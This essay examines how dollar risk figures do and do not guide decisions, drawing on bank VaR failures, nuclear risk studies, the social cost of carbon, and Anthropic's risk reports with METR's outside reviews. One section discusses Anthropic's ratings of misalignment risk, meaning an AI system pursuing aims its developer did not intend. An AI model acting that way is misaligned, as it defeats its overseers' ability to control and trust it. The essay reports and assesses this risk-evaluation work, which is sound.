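The FAIR Institute, which advocates risk quantification, argues in *The Board Understands Risk. Does the Business?* that the field's future depends on whether its insights change decisions, but it gives no measure of whether they do. Better evidence may already exist inside companies. In Gartner's 2023 survey, 70 per cent of respondents said their organisation had, or would have, a process for checking how quantification affected business decisions. Publishing the results of those checks, including cases where quantification made no difference, would be more informative than another satisfaction survey.

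### Boards and AI risk figures

None of these studies and surveys covers how boards use dollar figures for AI risk, and none includes a named example of a company that used one to make a decision.

The FAIR Institute's 2026 survey mostly covers AI as a tool for managing cyber risk. Eighty per cent of respondents were using AI for this purpose or experimenting with it, and 42 per cent saw automated risk quantification as one of its most valuable uses. A board may therefore receive a dollar figure produced with the help of AI before it receives one about the risks of AI. Thirty-two per cent of respondents were concerned about the lack of mature models for assessing AI-specific risks.

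Experience with cyber risk may also be a poor guide to how boards will use AI risk figures. A cyber risk figure usually supports a request to spend money on protection, while an AI risk figure may count against a project the directors already favour. In Gartner's 2025 survey, 71 per cent of boards wanted their companies to take more technology risk, and directors ranked AI first among investments likely to raise shareholder value.

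The two analysts in the data-leak example disagreed only about the cost of the worst leaks, but one estimated an expected annual loss of $1.1m and the other $4.2m. A board considering an AI assistant that should earn $3m a year before any losses from leaks would approve it on the first estimate and reject it on the second. A board that wants the project therefore has a reason to prefer the lower estimate, and so does the executive who chooses which estimate to present.

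### What AI developers publish

Anthropic states its main conclusions about catastrophic risk in words. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a chain of claims with evidence for each, similar to a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. One part concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, two using the word "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely".

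Four moderate pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion, but only if they are fairly independent. In a hypothetical case, each piece is three times as likely to appear when a model is free of the problem as when it has it. If the initial probability of the problem is 50 per cent, one piece lowers it to 25 per cent, and four independent pieces to about 1 per cent. If all four rest on the same tests, the probability stays close to 25 per cent. Readers can't tell from the verbal ratings alone how much overlap Anthropic allowed for.

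Describing risk in words also leaves the size of the remaining risk unclear. Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment is "likely to be mitigated". People typically take "likely" to mean 69 per cent, which implies that safeguards would fail 31 per cent of the time. If a reader takes it to mean 95 per cent, the implied failure rate is 5 per cent, about a sixth as high.

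Changes in the ratings have the same drawback. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August. A reader can see that the rating rose, but not whether the risk doubled or increased tenfold. The post also says that Anthropic's assessment for known types of chemical and biological weapons worsened after the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automated filters that it had not noticed earlier. The disclosure is more informative than the new rating because it identifies what failed and for how long.

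Dollar estimates are absent partly because of which risks are covered. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the August report leaves cyber risk out of its core threats, apparently because Anthropic does not consider it catastrophic enough by itself. He thinks this is a mistake. Outside researchers such as Murray and colleagues have done more to put dollar figures on cyberattacks than on any other harm.

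Anthropic also sets thresholds for what its models can do, including how far they can automate AI research and help develop novel biological or chemical weapons. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend. When developers use a dollar figure, such as the $100bn of extra damage that GovAI mentions, it can be a limit rather than a forecast, and they can state it without publishing the probability of reaching it.

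### What outside reviewers found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has checked several of Anthropic's ratings. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development as "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the evidence Anthropic gave did not adequately support that rating.

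By August the rating was "low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true, since an early warning is only useful if it comes before the risk is high. A dashboard that showed only "low", or only a small expected loss, would hide that the company might need to prepare for something worse.

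METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Speed is easier to quantify than catastrophic risk because evaluators can measure it with test scores. Even so, the estimate is imprecise, since the top of its range is more than twice the bottom.

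Readers can't fully check that estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic withheld it because it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's judgement.

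Other reviews gave METR less access or less control. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR (2026) drafted the summary of a pre-release evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR again stated its central judgement in words, saying the model was "unlikely" to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

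METR has begun to assess companies other than Anthropic. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. Such reviews can test whether the evidence supports a rating. Outsiders would also need records of what the company planned before the assessment to learn whether a rating ever delayed a release or changed its terms.

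## What happened when banks ran risk on dollar figures?

Supervisors and legislators have obtained banks' internal papers after large trading losses, so outsiders can see which risk figures executives had and what they did with them. Banks also have the longest record of managing risk with a single dollar figure. By the early 1990s, JPMorgan's chief executive received a one-page summary of the bank's risk at 4.15 every afternoon. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, agreed to let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they need against trading losses. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

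Banks usually measure trading risk with value at risk (VaR), the loss a bank expects not to exceed over a set period with a set probability. A bank with a one-day VaR of $100m at 99 per cent expects to lose less than $100m on 99 days out of 100. VaR does not measure how much the bank might lose on the other day. It also depends heavily on the chosen probability. For the AI assistant's data leak, the yearly VaR would be zero at 80 per cent, because 82 per cent of years have no leak, and about $20m at 99 per cent.

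VaR has far more data behind it than any estimate of AI risk. Many traded assets get a new price every day, so five years provide about 1,250 daily changes. A bank can compare each day's result with the VaR it calculated the evening before. If a 99 per cent VaR is correct, losses should exceed it on two or three of the year's 250 trading days. If losses actually exceed it five times as often, the bank has a better than 99 per cent chance of seeing at least five such days in a year, and five are enough to raise its capital requirement under the Basel rules. A company that estimates its yearly AI losses gets one result a year, so it would need 250 years to run the same test.

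### What UBS's figures left out

Between 2007 and mid-2008, UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, wrote down about $42.8bn on investments tied to US mortgages and other consumer debt. It explained the first of these losses in a report to shareholders in April 2008. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the country's banking supervisor, then confirmed the bank's account in *Subprime Crisis* (2008).

About half the total came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool debts and sell claims on the pool in layers. The lowest layer takes the first losses, and the "super senior" layer at the top loses money only after every layer below it is wiped out. UBS held $50bn of super senior CDOs, which had the top credit rating, AAA. The bank's models treated them much like AAA corporate or government bonds, so they added almost nothing to VaR, and staff left them out of key risk reports.

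Hedging hid these positions further, because senior managers saw them only after hedges were subtracted. In the largest group, according to the shareholder report quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, UBS typically bought protection on 2 to 4 per cent of a position's value. The trading desk then "considered the position as fully hedged", because past prices suggested it would never lose more. A $1bn position with 3 per cent protection would therefore have appeared to senior managers as zero, even though a 20 per cent fall in its value would cost $200m, of which the hedge would cover $30m. UBS eventually wrote down $21.7bn on its super senior CDOs, or 43 per cent of the $50bn.

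UBS's senior managers never received a concise overview of the bank's total subprime holdings. Until mid-2007, the reports they did receive were optimistic and stressed the hedges, the AAA ratings and how easily UBS could sell the holdings. The group's executives relied mainly on stress tests, which estimate losses in an imagined crisis, but staff had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, in the trade publication Risk.net, both value at risk (VaR) and the stress tests drew on data from five years of growth. A thousand daily prices from a rising market contain little information about a crash, so even VaR had less relevant data than the number of observations suggests.

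The Commission found no evidence that managers knowingly took incalculable risks for bigger bonuses, or that risk controllers ignored dangers they had recognised. Traders presumed the bank's risk controls were robust and relied on them. Executives trusted them too, and put off a hard limit on the size of the balance sheet until mid-2007. A limit on the face value of super senior CDOs would have been crude, because it ignores differences in risk, but the $50bn would have counted towards it.

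UBS also had qualitative warnings, including gloomy findings about subprime mortgages published by its research analysts. Internal auditors told a risk committee that AAA-rated CDOs could suddenly lose their protection. The committee ordered a detailed review of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. The market risk control team also failed to challenge the CDO desk sufficiently as its holdings grew, according to AFP's *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008).

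VaR was only part of the problem, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission blames a chain of weaknesses. VaR was standard across the industry, yet some of UBS's competitors had begun to cut their exposure to US housing in the third quarter of 2006. But at UBS, the same low VaR figure kept the positions out of reports, kept them within limits and reduced the capital that the bank had to hold against them.

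Risk.net reported in *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* that UBS removed its US mortgage positions from its daily VaR calculation in 2008, saying VaR was "neither an adequate measure" of such risks nor an appropriate way to control them. This was candid, but the positions then counted as zero in the daily total, just as deaths count as zero on a dashboard that prices only financial losses.

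### How JPMorgan's VaR halved in January 2012

JPMorgan's VaR showed a growing risk, and the bank then changed how it calculated VaR. The risk came from its Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits and held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders called one of its London staff the "London Whale" because of the size of the trades. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the events from emails, recorded calls and internal reports in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

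In mid-January 2012 the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125m. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary limit of $140m while staff finished a new model that they expected to lower the figure. For 27 January the office's VaR was $132m under the old model and $66m under the new one. The office's own limit was $95m, so changing the model moved it from 39 per cent over the limit to 31 per cent under it without selling any positions.

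By the end of March, the net face value of the portfolio's contracts had grown from $51bn to $157bn. The portfolio went on to lose at least $6.2bn. In May the bank abandoned the new model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67m to $129m.

The halving alone doesn't prove that anyone meant to evade the limit. Staff had started work on the new model before the breach, they believed the old one overstated the risk, and the bank's model reviewers approved the change. But the breach gave staff a reason to hurry. JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that staff ran the model in spreadsheets they updated by hand, and that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the correct formula would divide the change of 2 by 5 and get 40 per cent. The faulty one would divide it by 10 and get 20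 per cent. The error therefore made markets look half as volatile. Traders would probably have found it much sooner if it had doubled their VaR, because they would have had a reason to look for it.

The bank had also told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. Selling the existing positions would have been expensive, so the traders bought others meant to offset them. This was supposed to lower the calculated risk, but it made the portfolio much larger and harder to sell.

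Another of the bank's models, designed to estimate extreme losses over a year, indicated in early 2012 that the portfolio could lose $6.3bn, but a risk manager in the office dismissed the result as garbage. The close match with the actual loss was partly luck, since the model estimated losses in a very bad year and didn't forecast that year's loss. Even the old VaR of $132m was no guide to a loss 47 times as large, because it measured the risk of one day's ordinary trading, not the cost of getting out of a position that few others wanted to buy.

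### How a limit can reward a bad trade

Traders can also satisfy a VaR limit without changing the model, by choosing risks that VaR doesn't capture. Suppose a contract earns $10,000 on most days but has a 0.5 per cent chance each day of losing $5m. On average, it loses about $15,000 a day. But it makes money on 99.5 per cent of days, so its VaR at 99 per cent is zero. A trader who has used up a VaR limit could still add the contract, and might collect bonuses for months before the loss arrived.

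The Basel Committee later chose to base trading capital on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 per cent of cases. For this contract it is about $992,000, so the trade would no longer look free. But someone still has to estimate the 0.5 per cent chance and the $5m loss, and a trader who wants the contract has a reason to argue for lower numbers.

A limit can push a company towards risks that its figure misses, even if nobody is dishonest. UBS's directors set ambitious profit targets for the investment bank and repeatedly refused requests for higher risk limits. Super senior CDOs let the investment bank grow while using very little of its limits. The Commission doesn't say that the limits caused the build-up, but a business under pressure to grow would naturally expand where the measured risk was lowest.

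### When banks modelled the worst year in a thousand

Banks' operational risk models are a better guide to AI risk than VaR is. Operational risk covers losses from failed processes, people or systems and from outside events, including fraud, cyberattacks and legal penalties. If a bank's AI assistant leaked customer data, the cost would count as an operational loss.

The Basel Committee's rules agreed in 2004 included the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), which let banks use their own models to set capital for operational risk if their supervisors approved. A bank had to estimate the total annual loss it would exceed in only one year in 1,000. It drew on its own past losses, other banks' losses, measures of its business and controls, and scenarios in which experts judged how often rare disasters might happen and what they would cost. Many banks then ran a Monte Carlo simulation of how often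 losses would occur and how large they would be, much as FAIR analysts do.

The data-leak example shows how unstable such an estimate can be. All three rows below assume 0.2 leaks a year and differ only in the curve for the cost of a leak.

| Cost of a leak | Expected annual loss | Loss exceeded one year in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original lognormal curve | $1.1m | about $75m |
| Lognormal curve with the 95th percentile raised from $20m to $80m | $4.2m | about $440m |
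| PERT curve with a maximum of $20m | $0.9m | less than $20m |

The highest expected annual loss is less than five times the lowest, but the highest one-in-1,000-year loss is more than 20 times the lowest. A bank that replaced the original curve with the PERT curve could cut its capital by more than 70 per cent with almost no change in its average loss.

Loss records could hardly show which curve was right. Ten years of records from 100 banks give 1,000 bank-years. Even if every bank's estimate were correct and their losses were unrelated, there would be a 37 per cent chance that no bank had exceeded its figure. Supervisors could question the data, the scenarios and the mathematics, but they couldn't rely on later losses to check the estimates, as they could with VaR.

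The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed that banks stop using their own models to set capital requirements for operational risk. The committee's review had found that this approach was inherently complex and that banks' modelling practices varied too much for their results to be comparable. Both problems had made capital requirements more variable and "eroded confidence" in them. Few people still defended the approach by then. The committee's secretary general said that views on it "largely converge", according to Risk.net's *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*.

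The Basel Committee (2016) announced that one formula would replace both the banks' models and the three simpler methods that other banks used. The European Banking Federation's *EBF final response to the BCBS consultative* (2016) described it as "a single non-model-based method" that still took account of each bank's own losses. The committee adopted a revised version in December 2017.

The final formula starts from a measure of the bank's size, based mainly on its income and expenses, and adjusts the result for its average losses over ten years. A bank with a size measure of €2bn starts at €270m of capital. If it has lost an average of €18m a year, the requirement stays at €270m, and if it has lost twice as much, the requirement rises to about €335m. National authorities may drop the adjustment for losses. The EU and the UK have dropped it, so their requirements depend only on size.

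This formula is blunt, because two banks of the same size may run very different risks, and a new danger adds nothing to the requirement until it affects the bank's accounts. Expert scenarios, the forward-looking part of the old approach, no longer count towards the minimum. But any supervisor can now recalculate the figure from the accounts, and a bank can't lower it by choosing a different curve.

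The Basel Committee still lets banks use their own models for trading risk, where daily results can expose a bad model. It withdrew that permission where the capital requirement depended on extreme losses that almost nobody had observed. Most estimates of catastrophic AI risk also depend on such losses.

### The case for keeping a number

Defenders of VaR can fairly ask what a bank should use instead. A bank needs some limit on its traders, and a trader told only to "be prudent" doesn't know when to stop. Face value is hard to manipulate, but by that measure $1bn of short-term government debt counts the same as $1bn of risky company loans. Before VaR, trading desks reported in different units, so a chief executive couldn't easily see that several desks had made the same bet. Adding up the desks' VaR, with an allowance for losses that tend to occur together, could reveal the shared bet.

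JPMorgan's old model showed that one office had taken the whole bank over its limit, early enough for the bank to reduce the position. The bank instead raised the limit, changed the model and dismissed the $6.3bn warning, so much of the blame belongs to the people who overrode the figures. This is a better defence of the arithmetic than of the system, because a limit is supposed to hold even when people want to ignore it.

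Investigators also chose both cases because they were failures. Nobody investigates when a VaR limit prevents a large loss. The cases can therefore show how a dollar figure goes wrong, but not how often it does, or whether banks without VaR would have lost more.

### Where AI differs

The banking risk that applies most directly to AI is that of hiding a large exposure behind a safeguard. For the company whose AI assistant relies on a single filter, a UBS-style report would show only the expected losses of $1.1m a year while the filter works. If the report also included the $53m a year expected without the filter, directors could see how much depends on it.

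People will probably also push to lower AI risk estimates that block something they want to do, and regulators who set AI risk thresholds will have to account for this. AI estimates are easier to shift than VaR was, because an analyst can replace an expert or narrow a scenario without making a spreadsheet error. They are also harder to correct. JPMorgan restated its VaR within four months, after losses and a review exposed the model's flaws, but an AI developer that halved its estimate of catastrophic harm might never see an outcome that proved the estimate wrong. Banks' rules for reviewing models are therefore relevant to AI, but reviewers would have far fewer outcomes to check the reasoning against.

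The replacement formula for operational risk would work badly for AI developers. A bank's income is a rough guide to how much can go wrong inside it, but an AI developer's income may have little to do with the harm its models could cause. A small company could give away a dangerous model, earn nothing from it and face a capital charge close to zero. Past losses would be no better as a guide, because a developer can have none before its first disaster.

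Capital also protects against bank losses better than it would against harm from AI. A bank's losses fall first on its shareholders, and a supervisor can make it hold enough capital to absorb most of them. This protection is imperfect, and the Swiss state still had to rescue UBS in October 2008. But if an AI developer set aside $1bn, that would not make a computer worm less damaging to the hospitals it shut down. The developer could at most compensate them afterwards. A bank can also usually sell a position it regrets, even if at a heavy loss, whereas a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

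## How have regulators used contested risk estimates?

In the early 1970s, American regulators had to judge the chance of a type of reactor disaster that had never happened. About 50 large commercial reactors were running, and none of their cores had melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, was the first full attempt to calculate the risk, and it included a graph of property damage in dollars. The NRC praised the study when it published it, but just over three years later it declared the overall estimate unreliable. The case resembles catastrophic AI risk more closely than bank trading does, because regulators had no daily results to check the model against.

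### Why the government wanted a number

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957 it published an estimate of the damage from a worst-case reactor accident, but had no realistic estimate of the probability. According to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), an NRC history, some experts refused to give a probability because doing so would suggest that somebody could know it. A 1965 update predicted more damage because reactors had grown. The AEC hired a company to estimate the probability of such an accident, and the company's estimates ranged from one in 100 million a year to one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC didn't believe them and did not publish the update. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, the AEC refused but promised a new study.

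Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study with Saul Levine of the AEC. Sixty people worked on it over three years, and it cost about $4m. They used diagrams called event trees to trace what might follow one mishap, such as a burst cooling pipe, and fault trees to trace a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The team estimated a probability for each branch and combined the estimates.

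Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of running a reactor, and that each of two backup pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million years. But if one pump failure in ten comes from a mistake that disables both pumps, such as faulty maintenance, a meltdown is about 11 times as likely. Engineers call this kind of shared failure a common cause failure, and the study's treatment of it became a main point of dispute.

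### One in five billion

Few people read the full study, but many read its executive summary. It gave a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident as one in 5 billion, with 100 plants running, compared with one in 2 million for lightning and one in 4,000 for car accidents. The graph of damage in dollars showed nuclear plants as about 1,000 times less likely than other sources to cause similarly large losses.

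The summary did contain caveats. Notes under the graphs said that the nuclear probabilities might be five times too high or too low. A footnote explained that the graphs counted only deaths soon after an accident, because the team had no comparable figures for delayed deaths from other kinds of disaster. The team also declined to judge whether the risk was acceptable.

Officials were less restrained. In 1974 the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Unlike poker odds, which can be worked out by counting cards, the accident odds depended on estimates that other engineers disputed. The NRC's press release for the final study called it a "realistic assessment" and repeated its most reassuring comparisons, according to papers that a later NRC chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979).

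### What the Lewis review found

In 1977 Representative Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC asked seven outside experts to review it. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group, which included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues reported in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978) that they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that the error ranges were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

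The reviewers found some errors that overstated risk and others that understated it. The study did not account for operators improvising during an accident, as staff had done during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, so it probably overstated some risks. But it handled common cause failures badly, and the reviewers did not accept that fires, earthquakes and human error added as little risk as the study claimed. Some of its statistical methods were also wrong. Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

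The largest commercial reactors had run for a combined total of about 300 years without a meltdown. With 95 per cent confidence, that record rules out only rates above roughly one meltdown per 100 years of reactor operation, so any lower estimate had to come from the model. Frank von Hippel, a member of the panel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the true rate was far below that limit.

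Other reviewers thought the panel was too pessimistic about the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the panel's findings with those of the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study had most likely overstated the risk and, at worst, had understated it by a factor of less than four.

Lewis and colleagues criticized the executive summary most harshly, calling it a poor description of the study that had "lent itself to misuse". The full report was so hard to follow that outside experts struggled to trace a calculation through it, which had weakened the peer review. Yet the panel considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. Officials had made more use of the reassuring total than of the details that could have made reactors safer. The study had shown that small leaks and human error contributed substantially to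 the risk, but the panel complained that the NRC had given these findings too little attention in its research and rules.

### What the NRC did with the estimate

On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the overall estimate as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method, and it gave its staff detailed rules:

- They could send out the summary or the full study only with the Lewis review and the NRC's statement attached.
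- They could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision.
- They could use them to compare designs or requirements, if they took the Lewis criticisms into account.
- They had to check how far past licensing decisions had relied on the study.

The third rule is consistent with the second because a mistake common to two designs may leave their ranking unchanged. But comparing reactors with lightning means comparing a calculation with a count of actual deaths, so every mistake in the calculation affects the answer.

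Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, though little radiation reached the public. Its normal cooling pumps had failed, and a relief valve had opened as intended but then stuck open. The control panel showed the valve as closed, so the operators did not realise coolant was escaping, and they shut down pumps that the core needed.

Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the study had identified small leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns. The team had not foreseen the exact sequence of events, and the damaged reactor was of a different make from the two it had analysed. Even so, the accident restored the method's reputation. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account by the NRC's historian, commissions of inquiry called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the agency's chairman considered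 it important for licensing and setting research priorities.

### Why both sides cite the study

Supporters of quantification point to Three Mile Island. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the 1975 study with identifying the weaknesses that led to the accident, and says this restored the study's credibility. A 1990 NRC study of five plants, with 15 more years of data, reached similar results and found the plants somewhat safer than the 1975 estimates suggested.

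Critics cite the one-in-5-billion figure and later plant assessments. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that one was about 13 times as likely as the other to have an accident, then revised that to twice as likely. The group objects that the NRC has let owners cut back on safety tests and inspections based on such calculations.

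Neither side's evidence refutes the other's. Three Mile Island supported the study's list of what could go wrong, but one accident is weak evidence of how often accidents happen, because a single event is statistically compatible with rates that differ by a factor of about 200. The 1990 study is better evidence for the totals, although it was another calculation of the same kind. The Tennessee plants show that the totals can be unstable, but engineers may still learn something from working them out.

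A correct warning didn't guarantee action, either. The 1975 study identified a complete loss of electrical power as an important route to a meltdown, but the NRC didn't issue a rule on it until 1988. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out emergency power at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactor cores melted.

### Informed by the number, but not bound by it

In 1995 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment in all its regulatory work, as far as the methods and data allowed. A white paper attached to *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 1999) explained how to apply the policy. It defined a "risk-based" decision as one that depends solely on the numerical results. The NRC rejected that approach for reactors because of uncertainties such as whether analysts had thought of every kind of accident. It did allow the use of calculations to show compliance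 with some limits, such as those on radiation doses.

The NRC chose "risk-informed" decisions instead, in which officials weigh the results of risk assessments alongside engineering judgement, safety margins and defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that safety never depends on a single one). Suppose an assessment shows that a third backup pump barely reduces the risk of a meltdown. A risk-based regulator would let the owner remove it, but a risk-informed regulator might require the owner to keep it in case the analysts had missed a way for the other two to fail together.

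This rule guards against errors in the model, but it does not set how much weight a number should get, which the white paper leaves to the details of each issue. An owner who wants fewer inspections can stress the low estimate, and an official who wants to refuse can stress defence in depth. The outcome may then depend on who argues better or on how closely outsiders are watching.

### A dollar figure that regulators applied directly

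US agencies have used the social cost of carbon more directly. It is the dollar value of the harm from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide, including damage to crops and property. Officials multiply it by the tons of emissions a rule would prevent and count the result among the rule's benefits.

Federal agencies began regularly putting a dollar value on lower emissions in 2008, after a federal appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule because the Transportation Department had given them no value. The court accepted that estimates varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero" (Department of Energy, 2024). In 2009 the Obama administration set up a working group to give every agency the same figures.

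The value then changed with the presidency. GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a review by Congress's audit office, compared the figures from the Obama and first Trump administrations. Both came from the same economic models, but the Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States, which cut the value for a ton emitted in 2020 from $50 to $7. The Biden administration restored the global figure, adjusted to $51 for inflation. In 2023 its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) produced a new central estimate of $190, and EPA (2024) attributes the increase to better science and methods.

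| Administration | Value of a ton emitted in 2020 | Damage counted | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | $50 | Worldwide | 3% |
| Trump, first term | $7 | United States only | 3% |
| Biden, from 2021 | $51 | Worldwide | 3% |
| Biden, EPA's 2023 estimate | $190 | Worldwide | 2% |
| Trump, second term | No official value | – | – |

The first two values are in 2018 dollars and the next two in 2020 dollars.

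The discount rate determines how much future damage counts today. Damage of $1,000 a century from now counts as $138 at 2 per cent, $52 at 3 per cent and just over $1 at 7 per cent. The first Trump administration also published values at 7 per cent, and its estimates in a 2019 rule on power plants ranged from $1 to $8 a ton. E&E News' *EPA floats sharply increased social cost of carbon* reported draft values from the EPA's new method that nearly tripled as the rate fell by one percentage point, from $120 at 2.5 per cent to $190 at 2 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent.

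Science played a part in the higher estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) compares the old and new methods at the same 2.5 per cent discount rate. The value for a ton emitted in 2030 is $89 under the old method and $140 under the new one, so the new method raised it by 57 per cent before any cut in the discount rate. But climate data cannot show whether American officials should count damage in Bangladesh. Supporters of a global value argue that harm abroad also affects Americans, and that other countries are more likely to cut emissions if the United States does. Opponents doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate, and want federal analysis to focus on effects at home.

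These choices could determine whether regulators adopted or kept a rule. If a rule costs $30 for each ton of emissions it prevents, its climate benefits alone justify it when a ton is valued at $50, $51 or $190, but not at $7. The Congressional Research Service reports that the lower estimates played a role in repealing or revising several earlier rules.

### When uncertainty became a reason to drop the figure

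President Trump withdrew the working group's estimates on his first day back in office in January 2025. That May, Clark, then the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to limit their analysis of greenhouse gases to what the law plainly requires (Clark, 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*). He expected "few to none" of their decisions to need a dollar value for the harm from emissions. He said that even agencies that had to quantify emissions should not put a dollar value on the harm, because the uncertainties were too great. He argued that dollar figures would mislead the public and lead officials to weigh very uncertain sums against more concrete costs.

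This false precision objection is partly fair, because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow over the next century and experts disagree about discount rates. But Clark's list of uncertainties begins with whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, and scientists have established that they are. The objection also doesn't justify leaving the harm out of the sum. An agency worried about false precision could publish a range, whereas omitting the harm in effect gives carbon a value of zero, which the appeals court had ruled out.

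The administration did not apply the same caution to every long-range figure. In February 2026 the EPA announced the repeal of its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with all the federal vehicle standards based on it (EPA 2026). The agency claimed savings of more than $1.3tn through 2055. According to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, the EPA's own analysis shows that the repeal's costs exceed those savings. Repealing the vehicle standards also leaves agencies with fewer rules in which a carbon value could matter.

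New governments changed the social cost of carbon even though all agencies shared one official value. A government that set an official price on AI damage would also have to choose whether to count worldwide or only domestic harm, and its successor could reverse that choice.

### What the dollar figures in AI laws mean

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a $1bn threshold for property damage to define which disasters they cover, not to estimate how likely such disasters are.

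Koessler and colleagues give an example of a risk threshold in which an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. California's law sets X at $1bn but has no number for Y, and describes the risk only as "foreseeable and material". Suppose one developer puts the yearly chance of a disaster causing at least $1bn in damage at one in 10, and another puts it at one in 10,000. The same $1bn figure applies to both, although the expected annual damage is at least $100m for the first and could be as little as $100,000 for the second. If a dashboard displayed the $1bn beside its loss estimates without explaining the difference, readers could easily mistake the legal threshold for an estimate of expected loss.

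The threshold also excludes some large harms. A thousand unrelated frauds of $5m each would cost $5bn without any incident reaching $1bn. A computer worm might cause losses far above $1bn, but mostly by interrupting business, as in Lloyd's scenarios. A court might have to decide how much of that loss counts as property damage.

The EU's AI Act addresses likelihood more directly, requiring measures against the risks of the most advanced general-purpose models to reflect both the severity and the probability of harm. Jackson and colleagues explain that the Code of Practice under the Act calls for developers to carry out risk modelling (tracing the steps by which an AI system could cause harm) and risk estimation (judging how likely and how severe that harm would be).

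The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. One developer could defend using a panel of experts and another a detailed simulation, and a regulator might have no way to compare the results. Bank supervisors had the same trouble, even though they had loss records. But a vague standard lets regulators demand better methods as they appear without rewriting the Code.

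### Should a limit on harm decide what developers may do?

Regulators in other industries set numerical limits on the probability of serious failures. Under an American aviation standard that Koessler and colleagues cite, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds instead. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 of them promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable, but under the agreement they could define it using capabilities, risk estimates or other factors.

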